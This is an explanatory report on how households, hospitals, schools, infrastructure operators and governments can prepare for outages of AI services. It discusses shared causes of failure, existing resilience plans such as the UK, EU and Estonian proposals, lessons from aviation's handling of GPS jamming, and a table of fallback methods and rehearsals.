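Services from different companies can fail for the same reason. They may share a network supplier, as some did with Cloudflare, or a physical site, as two competitors may have in Memphis. A loss of power can also make them all unavailable, and the user's own supply matters as much as the provider's. When mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity on 28 April 2025, AI services in other countries kept running, but many people could not reach them because their routers had no power and mobile networks were failing.

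Research by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, described in Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), found that AI systems that seem separate often share infrastructure, data and ways of making decisions. Shared data and ways of making decisions can lead two assistants to make the same mistakes. Asking one to check the other will then catch fewer errors than one would expect, so it remains useful to have a person with her own idea of the answer.

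An example with invented figures shows how much shared causes of failure matter. Suppose an office works 2,000 hours a year and its AI tool is down for 20 of them, or 1%. A second tool is down just as often. If the two fail independently, the second will be down for 1% of the first tool's 20 hours of downtime, or 12 minutes a year. But if a fault that takes down both tools causes two of those 20 hours, the office will have neither tool for about 2 hours 10 minutes a year.

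The second tool is still well worth having because it removes almost nine-tenths of the downtime. But if the office planned for only 12 minutes of downtime, it would underestimate the total by a factor of more than ten. The remaining hours are also likely to be worse than average, since a shared fault may affect the office's customers and suppliers too, and there will be fewer people to ask for help.

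A model that runs on an organisation's own computers doesn't depend on a provider, the cloud or an internet connection. It will usually be weaker than the service it replaces, and it won't last through a long power cut. Somebody also has to know how to start it, a skill people seldom use.

A witness told a UK Parliament committee that moving to cloud services "reduces some risks but concentrates others". A small clinic's own server probably fails more often than a large cloud company's, but when it does, other clinics can keep working.

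### What existing plans cover

The recent plan that deals most directly with AI failures is *Load-Bearing*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. In it, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that electricity grids, transport and communications increasingly rely on AI, while AI relies on electricity, water and communications. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. An AI failure at a bank might cause a needless fraud alert, but one at a water company might cut off the water supply.

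Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving people fewer chances to step in or go back to the old way. Bainbridge had a similar concern about plant operators, but hers was about whether they would be able to step in. A control room may keep its manual switches after the last person who could run the plant with them has retired. Pendleton and colleagues want safeguards now, before changing course becomes too expensive. Nobody has yet tested whether the changes they propose would work.

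The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) warns that the UK is underprepared for major emergencies and that existing plans deal with one crisis at a time. Its summary treats AI mainly as worsening other threats, such as cyberattacks, but the committee's concern about simultaneous failures also applies to AI outages. A power cut at night would disable a care home's lighting, phones and scheduling software together, and a separate plan for each might assume that the other two still work.

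The House of Lords National Resilience Committee wants resilience education from primary school to adult classes, more civilian volunteers and reservists, and a legal duty on companies and public services to run regular stress tests. The education could include how to work without AI. A stress test that checks only backup generators and spare servers would not show whether staff can do that. The committee also thinks the government's cyber security bill does not go far enough, according to Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*. Stricter security rules would make some outages less likely but would not help people cope with the rest.

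The British government has started a three-year public information campaign called Be Ready. UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) lists a committee's main recommendations, which include adding to the campaign a booklet for every household and an emergency app in several languages. None of the measures listed for the campaign specifically addresses losing AI services. The booklet would be more useful than the app in a network failure, because people who had not already downloaded the app could not get it. The committee also wants the government to test backup communications regularly and to drop its plans to switch off television broadcasts by aerial, which reach people without an internet connection.

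Baroness Coussins, who chairs the committee, wrote in PoliticsHome that Nordic governments already send such information to every household and to businesses. UK Government (2026) reports on progress with its resilience plan, including five chief resilience officers for local areas, and calls for every household, business and emergency responder to help prepare.

The European Union's Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025 is similar. It encourages households to keep enough supplies for 72 hours, and calls for schools to teach preparedness and for essential services to meet minimum standards. Its headline measures do not cover AI outages. A radio and three days of food and water would prepare a household for the worst of a power cut, but they would not help a man who has always asked an assistant how to adjust his insulin.

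Financial firms in the EU have more detailed duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. They must test their plans for technology failures at least once a year, consider whether they depend too much on one supplier, and have a way to leave any supplier that supports a critical function. Regulators also supervise the most important technology suppliers directly. An AI model that a bank rents over the internet would normally count as a technology service, so the rules cover many AI outages without naming them. But the rules deal mainly with systems and contracts, so a bank could meet them with a good second supplier and still have nobody who can assess a loan application by hand.

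In *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, Estonian experts Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026) recommend that a country start by choosing its "Minimum Viable State", the handful of functions whose loss would harm life, the financial system, public order or the running of the state. The government would then rehearse a fallback for each one. A regulator would have the power to suspend an unsafe service or force it into fallback mode.

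The plan is designed for cyberattacks that AI has made cheaper and faster, not for the loss of AI services. Its proposed national workforce of professionals, students and ordinary citizens is also for cyber defence. But the method works for any cause of failure, because it starts with the function to be protected rather than the threat. The power to force a service into fallback mode would also help when an AI system is still running but giving bad advice, provided that the fallback exists and people have practised it. Estonia has dealt with large cyberattacks since 2007, but that experience hasn't tested whether its officials could work for a week without AI.

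### Losing satellite navigation

Aviation has a longer record of planning for the loss of a digital aid. Jammers drown out the weak signals from navigation satellites, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofers send false signals, so the receiver shows a wrong position while appearing to work normally. Pilots therefore have to prepare for an aid that gives wrong information as well as one that stops working.

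In April 2024, two Finnair flights to Tartu, Estonia, turned back because of GPS interference. The approaches to the airport depended on GPS, although most airports offer an alternative. Finnair stopped flying there for about a month while the authorities set up an approach that did not need GPS. The new procedure allowed flights to resume without any change to the aircraft or crews.

In the United States, the FAA has been closing many of its old radio beacons but keeping enough of them that an aircraft that loses GPS almost anywhere in most of the country can reach an airport within 100 nautical miles and land without it. In Europe, EASA has published advice on jamming and spoofing since 2022. It recommends that crews near affected areas check their position against conventional navigation aids and stay ready to fly a conventional arrival.

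These measures cover the equipment, the procedure and the warning. Whether pilots can still navigate by radio beacon is less certain. Nearly all of the pilots Casner tested could tune a beacon, but hardly any could navigate by it without a significant error. If pilots today are no better, keeping the beacons will not be enough. They may be better, because crews who fly near war zones now meet interference often and have more reason to practise. An airline could find out by repeating Casner's test with its own pilots.

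Other services could copy aviation by maintaining an older method before anyone needs it. Aviation's cross-checks would be harder to copy. A pilot can check a doubtful satellite position against a beacon, instruments that track the aircraft's movement from its last known position, or an air traffic controller's radar. A social worker who doubts an AI summary of a 200-page case file can check it only against the file, so a plan for such work has to include time to read it.

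### A plan for each level

In one survey of people's dependence on digital tools, 34.1% expected serious disruption in their private lives if they lost AI and apps, and 15.3% expected it at work. The question covered AI and all other apps together, so much of the worry may be about maps, messages and payments. The answers are also predictions, and people are bad at predicting how well they will perform without help, as the Middlebury students were. The gap is still a reason to plan for homes as well as workplaces, because someone at home may have only a phone and no colleagues or technical department to help.

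Public services and households should both start by listing what AI now does for them and how long each task could wait. In a hospital, an urgent drug dose can't wait ten minutes, a discharge letter can perhaps wait until tomorrow, and next month's rota can wait a week. Most of the outages above were over within a day, so a paper method matters most for tasks that can't wait a day. Very few organisations will also need to plan for a month, the length of the Italian ban on ChatGPT, but those with few other options should at least decide what they would stop doing.

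| Level | What can't wait | Method without AI | Who has to know it | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | Reaching family, taking medicines, getting home | Paper list of numbers and doses, a street map, some cash, a battery radio | Every adult, and children old enough to travel alone | One day or journey a year without the phone |
| Hospital | Prescribing, urgent tests, handing over patients | Paper forms, printed dose tables and patient lists | Someone on every shift | Timed practice cases, some with planted errors |
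| School | Registers, allergies, emergency contacts | Printed lists, and lessons that work without software | Office staff and every teacher | One ordinary day a year |
| Infrastructure operator | Safe supply of power, water or transport | Running the system by hand at a steady, reduced level | Enough operators to cover several days of shifts | Regular manual running or simulator sessions |
| Government | Emergency calls, public warnings, essential payments | Broadcasts, telephone and paper | Named staff in each service | Joint exercises with companies and local services |

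The advice for households is common sense, as no trial has compared prepared and unprepared families in an AI outage. Most of the items cost very little, and several would also help in a power cut or after someone loses a phone. The paper list of medicines and doses should come from a doctor's or pharmacist's instructions, since an assistant may have given a wrong dose before it stopped working.

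Practice won't help everyone. A blind woman who uses an assistant to read her post and medicine boxes can't learn to read them on a phone-free day, so she needs a neighbour she can call or boxes with labels she can feel. Local services need to know who people like her are before they can check on them. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee recommends databases and data sharing so that emergency help reaches vulnerable people. Those lists should include people who depend on an AI aid, and they should also be printed.

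The best evidence comes from hospitals, although it is still thin. The German and South Korean exercises described earlier show that a hospital can rehearse a complete computer failure and count the errors staff make while working through cases. They don't show whether the rehearsals made patients safer in the next real failure. The exercises also dealt with the loss of records systems, not AI, so a hospital would need to add the tasks that AI has since taken over, such as drafting notes or marking suspicious areas on scans.

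Skill alone won't keep a hospital running at its usual speed during an AI outage. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clinic sees 30 patients a day and AI has cut the time for writing each set of notes from ten minutes to four. Without AI, the notes would take five hours a day instead of two, even if the doctors were skilled at writing them unaided. The clinic would have to bring in more staff, shorten the notes or see fewer patients. If managers decide in advance which appointments to cancel, staff won't have to choose while patients are waiting.

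Someone must also have the authority to switch off an AI tool that is still running but seems to be wrong. Staff have to stop using a tool when it goes down, but one that starts giving strange advice may stay in use for hours while each nurse assumes somebody else has reported it. A hospital could name one person on every shift who can switch the tool off, and give that person a number to call that doesn't depend on the tool's network.

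AI outages are easier for schools to handle, because most lessons can wait or change. Pupils also get regular practice working without AI in supervised exams. But schools still need to know which children are in the building, who is allergic to what and whom to call. A printed list is enough for this if somebody keeps it up to date. There seems to be no research on schools during AI outages.

Workplaces should also decide what staff may do during an outage. After the Cloudflare failure, Krebs on Security published questions for firms, asking whether people had moved work to their own devices, home Wi-Fi or unapproved services, and whether accounts opened "just for now" were still in use. People who lose their usual AI assistant can similarly paste a confidential document into a free chatbot on their own phone within a minute. The outage plan should say whether staff may switch tools, and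 to which ones. Staff also need a paper copy, because a plan stored in Microsoft's shared folders would have been hard to open on 12 November.

At a power station or waterworks, the most dangerous moment is the handover from a failed AI system to a human operator. The operator doesn't have the time that Bainbridge's manual operators took to get a feel for the process. Engineers can give operators that time by designing the plant to settle into a safe, steady state when the AI stops. This design argument is based on her account and needs testing in simulators before anyone relies on it.

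Operators can also limit how much they hand over to AI. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) points out that AI systems trained on past data struggle with failures that spread between systems in ways the data did not include. It proposes four levels of human oversight, which a company would choose according to how complex and risky a task is and how bad a failure would be. Every level assumes that the overseer could do something useful, so a company that closely supervised its riskiest tasks would still have to keep its supervisors in practice. The law requires airlines to do this in simulators. Regulators of other infrastructure could require something similar, but there is no evidence yet on how often their operators would need to practise.

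Governments, unlike households and hospitals, can find out which AI services share a cause of failure. After 3 September, a hospital that used Claude could not have learned from public information whether Grok was a safe backup, because neither company said whether the two services had failed for the same reason. Microsoft published a detailed account of its outage eight days after it began. A rule that made large AI providers do the same, and disclose to regulators which data centres and network companies they rely on, would let customers choose a second supplier that is separate from the first. This too is only a proposal. Providers may object that such a list would help attackers, which is a reason to give it to regulators instead of publishing it.

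Governments can also use stress tests to measure how well staff work without AI. If ministers accept the committee's proposal for a legal duty to run stress tests, they could require some in which the AI tools are switched off, staff do a sample of real tasks and an independent assessor marks the results. The first round would probably embarrass some services, but it would give each service a baseline score for unassisted work, which almost none has today.
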